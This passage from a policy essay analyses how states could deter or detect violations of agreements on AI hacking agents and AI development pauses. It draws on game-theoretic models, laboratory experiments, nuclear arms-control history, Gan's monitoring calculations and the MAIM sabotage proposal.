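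Fearon also points out that arms bought for deterrence make peace less attractive to the state that pays for them. That state then has more reason to attack, so its rival needs more arms too. In the hacking example, suppose that each state spends 1 per period on defences and that only the winner of a decisive attack can stop spending. Compliance then has a payoff of 2 and failure a payoff of 0, and the limit on s falls from 2/7 to 1/4. The defences improve deterrence only if they reduce the attacker's chance of success by at least that difference, about 4 percentage points.

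The effect of patience is less clear in Fearon's work than in the other models. In a version of the 2011 model in which the chance of winning rises gradually with arms, greater patience can raise or lower the safe level of arms. Patience reliably favours attack only when most of the attacker's losses come early and its gains last a long time.

### Two experiments on the shadow of the future

Two experiments at the same laboratory in Los Angeles found that a higher chance of further rounds had opposite effects in the two kinds of game. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had 390 undergraduates play a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as a single round of the hacking case. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether a pair would continue. Depending on the treatment, a match lasted a single round or had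 a 1/2 or 3/4 chance of continuing after each round.

Cooperation rose from 9% in single rounds to 38% when the chance of another round was 3/4. In the other sessions, the players knew exactly how many rounds there would be. In the last of four rounds, 11% of them cooperated, compared with 35% in the fourth round of the matches that might continue. The players were evidently responding to the possibility of later retaliation, not just to playing more rounds.

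Dal Bó's players also responded to the kind of threshold that the compliance condition gives. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, one of which made cheating slightly more tempting. The formula for permanent punishment requires a continuation probability of at least 0.54 for the more tempting payoffs and 0.45 for the others. When the probability was 0.5, both players cooperated 3% of the time with the more tempting payoffs and 19% of the time with the others.

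McBride and Skaperdas used the same three probabilities and the same way of rotating partners to make the results comparable. Their 72 participants chose between splitting a prize of 100 points and fighting over it. Each player paid 30 points for arms, so if both chose to split, each earned 20 points that round. If either chose to fight, the computer picked a winner at random and the fight destroyed 30 points. The winner received the full 100 points in any later round, and the loser received nothing.

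The threshold of 1/3 comes from the following average payoffs. In a single round, fighting earned a player 5 points and splitting earned 20. When the chance of another round was 0.5, fighting earned 55 over the match and splitting earned 40. When the chance was 0.75, fighting earned 155 and splitting earned 80.

| Chance of another round | Cooperation, Dal Bó | Choices to fight, McBride and Skaperdas | Pairs in which both chose to split, McBride and Skaperdas |
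|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 66% | 8% |

The trends run in opposite directions, as the two theories predict. The levels are harder to compare because, in a single round, players do better by cheating in the prisoner's dilemma but by splitting in the other game. At a continuation probability of 0.75, players chose the peaceful option about equally often in both games, at 38% and 34%.

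In single rounds, players chose to fight only 27% of the time, but about half of the pairs ended up fighting because either player could start a fight alone. A treaty between two states is fragile for the same reason.

Of the 72 participants, 39 followed the predicted pattern, choosing to fight more often at both of the higher probabilities than in single rounds. The difference between 63% and 66% is too small to mean much, though the theory predicts fighting at both probabilities anyway. Participants who could later explain why a longer match favoured fighting were much more likely to have behaved as predicted.

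This is good evidence that people understand the value of removing a rival, but weaker evidence about whether a threat of punishment could stop them. The participants were students who earned about $32 on average, and a player who lost a fight lost only points. Participants made one choice per match and could not choose a later punishment, so nobody could threaten one. When another round was likely, fighting also offered both players a higher average payoff than peace, so a participant could choose it without wanting to harm anyone. That is hardly true of a government planning to disable another country's forces. An experiment that offered the same players both small violations and a decisive act, and let survivors punish, would test the argument more directly.

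### How much failure an agreement can tolerate

Even if deterrence works in most years, an irreversible act leaves much less room for mistakes than a theft does. A leader may misjudge the odds, or an official may act without permission. Some irreversible harm may not benefit the violator at all and may result from a miscalculation or an accident that no penalty would have prevented.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone commits an irreversible act despite the threat of punishment. The chance of avoiding such an act for twenty years is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. For a small violation such as theft, the same 5% a year would mean an average of one theft in twenty years.

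To keep the risk of an irreversible act below 10% over twenty years, the combined yearly chance across all parties that could commit it has to be about 0.5% or less. If five states each have an independent 1% chance per year, the combined chance is about 5%, so a treaty may be dangerous even when each member seems very reliable.

This calculation assumes the same risk every year, which may be too pessimistic if the victims' defences improve. If the yearly risk started at 5% and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 10% however long the agreement lasted.

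## The view that large attacks are easier to deter than small ones

Many strategists who study nuclear weapons or computer networks would say the disabling strike is easier to deter than the shipyard thefts, although so far it has looked much harder. Governments put up with a steady stream of minor intrusions, but cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack are rare, perhaps because attackers fear retaliation.

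### Why governments trace and answer large attacks

The political scientist Jon Lindsay made this case in *Tipping the Scales*, a 2015 article on whether hackers' anonymity rules out deterrence. Lindsay argued that the many failures to deter attacks on minor targets are poor evidence about whether attacks on major ones can be deterred, because the victim of a serious attack has more reason to investigate and respond. In the article's formal model, the costs of hacking and retaliation vary with the target's value, which results in many anonymous attacks on low-value targets and few on high-value ones.

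An ambitious attack is also harder to hide. An agent may need only a stolen password to copy one shipyard's drawings. An attacker that wants to shut down a country's ports has to learn many different systems, stay inside them for months and make everything work on the same day. Each step can leave evidence, and a defender who finds one intrusion early may spoil the whole operation. After such an attack, the victim can assign far more investigators than it would for stolen drawings, and will be more willing to reveal secret sources to its allies. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2015) called attribution a matter of degree and thought that governments often have enough of it. An attacker that wants a concession also has to make a demand, which narrows the list of suspects.

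A threat to retaliate for closed ports is easier to believe than a threat to retaliate for stolen drawings. The reasons Iklé gives for governments letting a breach pass, such as the wish to protect good relations, matter less when closed ports leave the public short of food and fuel.

The numbers from the hacking example can produce the same ranking. At δ = 0.9, the victim has to punish 5.6% of thefts to deter them, or 56% of violations worth ten times as much. If it punishes only 5% of thefts, because most seem too minor to dispute, the thief goes ahead. But if closing the ports would bring the same state a one-time gain of 10, and the victim would punish 80% of such attacks, the state holds back. The penalty in both cases is the end of the ban, but the larger attack is more likely to incur it.

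### Violations kept below the threshold

An adversary can exploit a victim's habit of ignoring small breaches. In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), Schelling gives the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in, then stands up, then wades, and before long the parents are calling to it not to swim out of sight. Schelling called this "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the term to at least the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten rivals by getting them to cut away one part of their own party after another.

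The method works because every commitment has a threshold below which nobody enforces it, and the threshold is usually unclear. A state can test it with an act it can disown as an accident or the work of a disobedient official. If the victim objects, the state withdraws without embarrassment. Otherwise the act becomes a precedent and the next one goes a little further. A government that has signed a ban on hacking agents could hack a delegation's emails, then a shipyard, then the shipyard's suppliers, and blame each intrusion on a malfunctioning agent.

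The victim may give way each time without making a mistake. In a formal model by Fearon, one state sets a new division of territory in every period, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. A war eliminates one of them, with odds that depend on how much territory each held before. In equilibrium, the first state uses what look like salami tactics, taking slices of territory that are each worth less to the victim than the risk of fighting, even though each loss weakens the victim in the next round.

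Maass finds that the tactic is more attractive when retaliation would be damaging, when the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, and when the aggressor can calm fears about what it will take next. Data theft fits the second condition especially well, since a victim can't take back copied drawings.

Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba. A country that cannot respond to every breach may also benefit from a reputation for sometimes responding when it doesn't have to, which Schelling compared to a booby trap placed at random. The compliance condition supports this, since occasional punishment can deter a violator who can't predict it.

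Nuclear weapons may give states more room to start minor conflicts. If two rivals can destroy each other, both have strong reasons to avoid a major war and to stop a minor conflict from growing into one, so each can start minor conflicts with less fear of escalation. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder described this effect, now known as the stability-instability paradox, in 1965. *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, a chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, treats it as the classic example of nuclear stability making lower levels of conflict less stable. *Coercion through Cyberspace*, by Lindsay and Gartzke, applies the paradox to hacking.

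The Cold War fits this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly but backed opposite sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. It is harder to tell how many of these conflicts nuclear weapons encouraged, because the two countries would have been rivals anyway.

### Persistent engagement

Some American strategists concluded that the United States should stop relying on deterrence against small intrusions. Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, argued that the deterrence strategy adopted in 2011 did not suit networks that keep rivals in constant contact and let skilled intruders hide. The alternative was to operate continuously in cyberspace, an approach the US military's Cyber Command adopted in 2018 as "persistent engagement".

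Its teams look for intruders on the networks of partner countries, as they did in Montenegro and Ukraine, and share what they find so that others can fix the same weaknesses. Governments can also dismantle an adversary's tools before it uses them, which is closer to denial than to punishment. In March 2022, the FBI disabled a large botnet, a network of hijacked devices, that Russia controlled but had not yet activated against American interests.

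Advocates of persistent engagement accept that deterrence may work against the largest attacks. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, wrote that threats of retaliation by any means, including military force, appear to dissuade cyber operations equivalent to an armed attack. They added that hostile operations against US interests had nonetheless grown in frequency, scale and sophistication over the previous fifteen years. The deterrent effect of threatening retaliation is difficult to test. States may have held back from large cyberattacks because they feared retaliation, had little reason to attack, or doubted that an attack would work.

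The second half is easier to accept, and it matters because small gains add up. A thief that gains 1 every year and is never punished gets a benefit worth 10 today at δ = 0.9, as much as the attack on the ports. The victim would have punished that attack but ignores the thefts. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, cite North Korea's digital thefts as an example because the proceeds help pay for missiles that American defences then have to stop.

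Fischerkeller and colleagues call persistent engagement an alternative to deterrence. *Deterrence in cyberspace* (2019), a commentary on the Australian policy site The Strategist, calls this a false dichotomy. It appeared just after American officials acknowledged that their offensive operations had stopped Russian disruption of the 2018 congressional election, and it argues that such operations can reinforce deterrence. Jack Snyder is more doubtful. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), he argues that disruption may burden adversaries but is unlikely to bring long-term stability. The cyber strategy that the Trump administration issued in March 2026 leaves the relationship between the two approaches unclear, according to *Brief, Bold and Beautiful*, a set of reactions from the London defence institute RUSI.

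Persistent engagement would also conflict with a ban on AI hacking agents. A victim that used such agents inside its rival's networks to disrupt the next theft would itself break the ban, and the rival might not believe that the purpose was defensive.

Another difficulty is that states can prepare a large attack through small intrusions. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that China has built a hacking apparatus able to wreak havoc during a conflict, and that the United States lacks both the defences and a credible deterrent to counter it. American threats have evidently not prevented these preparations, though they may still deter China from launching a large attack.

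### Wohlstetter on forces that can strike back

The view that large attacks are easier to deter assumes that the victim can still retaliate afterwards. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter explained why nobody should take this for granted. He wrote that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Most commentators at the time believed that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made a major war close to impossible, but Wohlstetter thought they were confusing having weapons with being able to use them after an attack.

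The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, thought that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the Americans kept the bombers at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a Russian attack.

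Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through its defences and destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation. The attacker can study all six for years and choose the moment when the force is weakest. If the last five are independent, the force needs about a 96% chance of clearing each one to have an 80% chance of retaliating. If its chance of clearing each one is 80%, its overall chance falls to 33%.

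No single remedy was enough. Dispersing bombers forces the attacker to send a larger raid, which the victim is more likely to detect, but an extra base costs the defender much more than an extra missile costs the attacker. Bombers in the air are harder to hit, but the average American bomber spent only about 4% of its time flying. Spreading control among many commanders helps a force survive but raises the risk of an accident in peacetime.

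The paper strongly influenced Schelling, as *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts. It also helps to explain a standard Cold War argument that vulnerable forces invite attack and so make a crisis more dangerous. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) summarises this argument.

### A successful attack on a victim that can still punish

The two rankings are compatible once the victim's power to retaliate enters the calculation. Suppose that the strike on the rival's command network is certain to succeed and brings the attacker 8 per period instead of 3. The attempt again costs 10 at the outset, which at δ = 0.9 is equivalent to 1 per period. This time, however, some of the victim's forces survive, and with probability q they impose a lasting loss of r per period, starting at once. The attacker expects 8 − 1 − qr, so it complies if

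3 ≥ 7 − qr,

which means that qr has to be at least 4. If q is 0.8, the loss has to be 5 per period, enough to cancel the attacker's whole gain of 5. If nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker 50 per period, a q of 8% is sufficient. Rovere's ten bombers would fail this test easily. Their combined chance of survival is about one in 100,000, so the loss would have to be 400,000 per period.

If the victim cannot retaliate, r is zero. The attack then yields 7 and compliance yields 3, so the state attacks, as in the earlier calculation.

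The table compares four cases at δ = 0.9. Gains and losses are present values, and the gain from the strike is net of the initial cost.

| Act | Gain to the attacker | Chance of punishment | Loss per period if punished | Expected loss | Does the state go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft | 1 | 5% | 2 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Closing the ports | 10 | 80% | 2 | 14.4 | No |
| Strike on the command network, victim can retaliate | 40 | 80% | 6 | 48 | No |
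| Strike on the command network, victim cannot retaliate | 40 | 0% | – | 0 | Yes |

The size of an attack therefore doesn't determine whether it is decisive. Closing a country's ports does enormous damage but leaves its armed forces and alliances intact. An intrusion that alters a few messages in a command network may do almost no visible damage and still be decisive, if those messages are orders to retaliate. A large attack may be the easiest to deter when the victim keeps its power to punish, because the victim will investigate thoroughly and can credibly threaten much more than ending the ban.

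### Could an AI-enabled attack remove the threat of retaliation?

The main objection to relying on this result for AI is that an attacker could target the victim's ability to retaliate. It could leave a submarine intact but stop the order from reaching it, which is Wohlstetter's third hurdle. It could also attack attribution, by deleting logs on the victim's machines or planting evidence that implicates another country. If this cut q from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss needed to deter the strike would double from 5 to 10 per period. And if AI agents could do the months of preparation that once took a large team, the difference in difficulty between an ambitious attack and a theft would shrink, which would weaken Lindsay's argument.

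The victim might not know that its deterrent had failed. In *The Cyber Commitment Problem and the Destabilization of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gartzke and Lindsay consider secret access to nuclear command systems. An attacker cannot reveal such access, because the victim would then close it. In a crisis, the victim may stand firm because it believes its forces work, but its confidence gives it no protection against an attacker that expects them to fail.

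Supporters of this view reply that a state can retaliate in several ways, and an attacker would have to disable all of them at about the same time. Submarines at sea, mobile missiles, systems with no network connection and the forces of allies have different weaknesses. Some can act without new orders. British prime ministers, for instance, write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The attacker also can't rehearse the whole operation on the real systems without risking discovery.

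If a victim has four independent means of retaliation and the attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each, at least one survives 59% of the time. A loss of about 6.8 per period is then enough to deter the strike. But if all four depend on one piece of software that the attacker has an 80% chance of disabling, the chance that any survives is only 20%, and the loss has to be 20 per period. Allies can help keep the systems separate, though they may be even more reluctant to punish than the victim, since they were not attacked.

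A victim may be unsure whether AI could disable so many systems at once, but that uncertainty gives it little reason to feel safe. Wohlstetter warned against assuming that an attacker shares the defender's doubts, because the attacker knows its own weapons and chooses when to use them.

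## The view that quick detection can restore deterrence

A state that could not retaliate after a decisive act may still stop the act from succeeding. If it discovers a breakout early enough, it can cancel the advantage the violator hoped to gain, so it doesn't need to punish anyone later. It has to act within the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the last point at which a response can restore the victim's position.

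### The American standard for nuclear treaties

The United States has judged nuclear treaties by this test for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* traces how the wording changed. In the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident they could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. The Reagan administration thought this standard was too weak. It believed the Soviet Union might also commit violations of no military importance, and that the United States would be harmed politically if it let them pass. Its standard of "effective verification" therefore covered lesser violations. In practice, the two standards looked much alike when officials asked the Senate to approve a treaty.

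Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to the administration, defined effective verification for senators in 1988, when they were considering the INF Treaty. If the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States wanted to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". *Senate Executive Report 111-6* quotes Nitze in its assessment of New START, a 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The committee that wrote the report remarked that his definition leaves out deterrence, since the most effective verification discourages violations in the first place. But timely detection can also deter, because a government that expects to lose the benefit of a breakout before it can use it has little reason to attempt one.

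New START met the standard partly through inspections. American inspectors could visit up to ten Russian missile, submarine and bomber bases a year and count the warheads on a missile of their choice, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave at least as much weight to the American forces themselves. Extra Russian warheads would have had little effect on submarines at sea, and the United States could have answered by loading stored warheads onto its own missiles and bombers. Russia was also building missiles so slowly that the committee doubted it could assemble a significant hidden force within 10 to 15 years.

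Detection is much less useful when the victim has no such response. The Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons, and the U.S. Senate committee conceded that the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks. Many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s shared Iklé's doubts and expected the United States not to respond to Soviet violations of nuclear treaties, because it would lack either the forces or the political will.

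*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) applies the standard to AI. Ideally, inspectors would discover a violation before the violator gained any meaningful advantage in AI development. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example of detection that fails this standard. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

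### A pause that one side may secretly break

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring a timely warning requires and how long two rivals would be willing to pay for it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted a test for agreements like Plan A, the main recommendation of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

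Gan's game has a leader and a follower. Each can pause or advance, and the payoffs are the same for both.

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The calculation assumes that two countries each value survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

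Like the hacking example, this is a prisoner's dilemma, but nobody can rely on later rounds to enforce the pause. The game covers a single review period, and a breakout that the victim discovers too late is final, so the violator cannot stop and the victim cannot punish it. Gan in effect assumes that a successful breakout is a decisive act, which makes the game a good test of what detection can do without later punishment.

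The leader first proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses in private whether to pause or advance. Inspectors discover a secret advance at random, at an average rate of m findings per month. If they find it within the response window of w months, the victim resumes its own development and both countries get the race payoff of 1.0. A later discovery does not change the outcome.

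### How much monitoring is enough

The chance that inspectors find nothing in w months is e^(−mw). A country that advances secretly therefore gets 3.2 with that probability and 1.0 otherwise. It prefers to comply if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides leaves 1.5 ≥ 2.2e^(−mw), so mw has to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ (xi) and uses it as a measure of temptation. The monitoring needed is then

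m ≥ ξ/w.

The cost of monitoring drops out, because both countries have paid it by the time they decide whether to cheat.

With a window of 12 months, m has to be about 0.032. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it in time. That is enough to deter a violator, because its payoff falls by 1.5 if inspectors catch it and rises by only 0.7 if they don't.

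This is the same decisive-act condition, except that monitoring now determines the attacker's chance of success. In Gan's example, a country complies as long as that chance is no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68%. In the earlier example of the disabling strike, the limit was 2/7, or 29%, because the prize was much larger. The victim would have to stop 71% of attempts in time, and ξ would be ln(7/2), or 1.25. For the same window, that requires more than three times as much monitoring as in Gan's example.

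Both countries also have to want the agreement. A pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27m per country, which limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At the start of the pause, deterrence costs each country 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains.

Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a critical window of 6.89 months. If the response window is shorter than that, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the two governments would rather race than pay for the inspections.

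### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan's follower starts six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, because 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion (knowledge that spreads from the leader), and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, its catch-up time would be (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times the leader's original lead, where u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. When u is about 3.9, catching up takes twice as long as the lead.

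The gap stays the same while both countries comply, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same rate for the compute used in training over the past decade, although the total stock of chips need not grow as fast. Because of diminishing returns, research capacity in Gan's model doubles only once a year. A secret programme that starts two years into the pause therefore has four times the research capacity to close the same gap. It needs about half as long as one started at the beginning, rather than a quarter, because the extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

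| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Monitoring cost per country | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months by month 18.9. After that, cooperation gives each country less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. An inspection system that was good enough when the governments signed may also become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to discover a programme, they have two months to spare if it began at the start of the pause, but they are too late if it began a year in.

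Gan found that the date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. That is effectively the end of a 36-month pause, because a later breakout could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
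|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

Safety research strengthens deterrence by making the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose from a breakout. Delay in responding weakens it, and two months may be optimistic. The leader in this example only has to resume its own research. Rebuilding its defences would take far longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of a new class of American submarine. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031.

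In Gan's model, the window shrinks as the follower's country gains compute, because the follower's research grows with that total. If inspectors kept every new chip out of secret projects, the window would be as long in month 24 as at the start. Supporters of Plan A have reason to think inspectors could come close. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The second point is less reassuring during a pause, because the open projects are standing still.

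Governments have also already lost track of many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China in violation of US export controls, about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than half of these chips. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres would probably find more of them than American export officials did, but the estimate suggests that hidden stocks could be large.

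### When the rivals are nearly equal

The follower in Gan's main example is weak. Its own research is equivalent to what it could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. If that share were about 7%, and the follower still started six months behind at the same speed, cooperation could last only until month 8. At about 18%, it could last only until month 2.5.

A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even with no diffusion. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the two countries would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months and make an agreement possible. But by Gan's formula, the agreement would hold for only about five months.

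If the two countries are also equally capable and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring can deter a violation, because a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately. Gan therefore assumes that the violator needs a lead of a certain size, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. If the required lead is six months, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it is 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4. Gaining that 12-month lead in secret takes 12 months if the work begins at the start of the pause, 7.0 months if it begins a year later and 3.9 months if it begins after two years.

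So the most evenly matched rivals have the least time to respond. But in past arms control, rough parity has usually made limits easier to accept. Daley doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, since a race might give one side a lasting monopoly. A leader that expected such a monopoly would not want to give its rival any warning.

### Deterring an attempt without stopping it

The 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that makes the same calculation as Gan. But a government might still attempt a breakout because it misjudges the odds or wants control more than its rival realises, and it would then have a 68% chance of success.

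To keep the chance of success at or below β, monitoring must satisfy m ≥ ln(1/β)/w. The table gives the minimum m for a 12-month window.

| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Findings per month needed | Monitoring cost per country |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 51% | 0.056 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.12 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.18 |
| 1% | 0.384 | 10.36 |

Since each country gains only 1.5 from the pause, the most monitoring the countries would accept still leaves an attempted breakout with about an even chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10% would require the unit cost of monitoring to fall from 27 to about 7.8.

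How much this matters depends on how likely an attempt is. If there is a 5% chance that someone tries during the pause, the overall chance of a successful breakout is 3.4% at the deterrence threshold and 0.5% if monitoring stops nine attempts in ten. Some governments would accept the higher figure and others would not, and engineers cannot settle that for them. Daley recalls that in early 1963, during negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests.

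### How far to trust the numbers

Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are illustrative and that there is no evidence for the values assigned to survival and control. The results depend heavily on these values. If both governments value control at 8 instead of 4, a breakout becomes more tempting, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to about month 11, even though each side will also pay more for monitoring. If only the follower values control that much, the critical window rises to about 12.5 months, and the agreement cannot start. The leader would have little way of knowing this beforehand.

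In the model, being overtaken also counts as decisive, though it is not obvious why it should in Gan's own simulation. If the follower breaks out at the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead, but then it has nobody to learn from and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule, overtakes it and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If all that mattered was who built such AI first, this follower would gain nothing decisive by breaking out, and the leader would not need to detect the breakout so quickly. The 18.9-month figure applies only if the follower could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

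Deterrence also requires the leader to restart a dangerous race when it catches the follower cheating. With the payoffs above, it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to the leader and waiting is worth 0.6. But this example assumes that the race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. If that chance exceeds about 53% and the other values stay the same, the leader prefers to wait, and a follower that understands this has no reason to fear discovery, however good the inspectors are.

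The simulation, which draws on the AI Futures Project's risk estimates, puts the chance of catastrophe in an immediate race at 80%, so the threat to restart is not credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart. Cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of full-speed development from 75% to 25%, the threat is credible from the beginning, but a pause is worth so much less that cooperation ends at month 0.1. Such an agreement works best when a race is dangerous enough that the parties want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that none of them would resume it.

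In the model, inspectors never make mistakes and everyone believes their findings, but real evidence would often be ambiguous. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a failed check on a chip's records might mean cheating, a random hardware error or faulty evaluation software. Deterrence suffers if a violator can pass off anomalies as malfunctions. If the leader acts on only half of the correct findings, inspectors have to produce twice as many, or 0.064 a month at the start, which is more than the countries would pay for. The post also gives a reason for optimism: a violator has to stay hidden every time, and a verifier can combine several methods. A series of anomalies is much harder to explain away than one, although waiting for the series uses up part of the window.

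The price of 27 also leaves out the value of secrets that inspections expose. Inspectors who check a data centre may learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips or which sites do military work. Daley adds that better analysis makes this worse, because it lets inspectors infer more from the same records. A government may respond by restricting access, which leaves the other side with more doubt and leads it to demand more inspections. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out Gan's agreement, so the value of exposed secrets could be enough to prevent one.

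### When the forbidden act takes hours

Gan's window is long because the violator has to do research. A large training run needs chips, power and months of coordinated work, all of which can reveal it before the model is ready. A ban on uses, by contrast, applies to models that already exist, and the disabling strike would be over within hours.

Suppose the attack needs six hours. As before, the victim has to detect and stop 71% of attempts. If it could respond instantly, its monitors would have to discover an attack in 4.8 hours on average. If it takes four hours to confirm the attack and decide what to do, only two hours are left for detection, and the average has to be 1.6 hours. If it takes six, even immediate detection would be too late. Response time therefore matters much more here than in a 12-month window, where a week's deliberation makes little difference.

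Governments faced the same problem with nuclear missiles, which give only minutes of warning. A passage reproduced by the blog Isegoria describes warning time and survivable forces as partial substitutes that compete for the same money. It says that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter an attacker, but that its owner faces an awful choice whenever the warning is uncertain. An automatic response to signs of an AI attack would save hours of deliberation but have the same drawback, since it could start a conflict over a software fault.

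The victim has more time if the attacker has to prepare. If an agent needs three months inside a command network before it can disable anything, the victim has three months to find it. The victim can then respond by simply closing the intruder's access, without having to decide whether to risk a war. An agreement would help most if it banned unauthorised access to command networks as well as the strike itself, because the violation would then begin while the victim's forces still worked.

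## The view that decisive acts must be blocked or disrupted beforehand

A government that doubts it would detect an intruder in its command network in time may want to intervene earlier, while its rival is still building the AI system. Proposals to intervene this early don't rely on the victim being strong enough to respond after a decisive act. But either someone has to act on suspicion, or every state has to accept limits in advance, including states that never meant to cheat.

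### Threatened sabotage

The most debated proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if a government comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will try to disable the project before it succeeds. They will see their survival at stake because the government could use the system to dominate them or could lose control of it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

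Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would attack a rival's AI project before anyone could use what it produces. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail.

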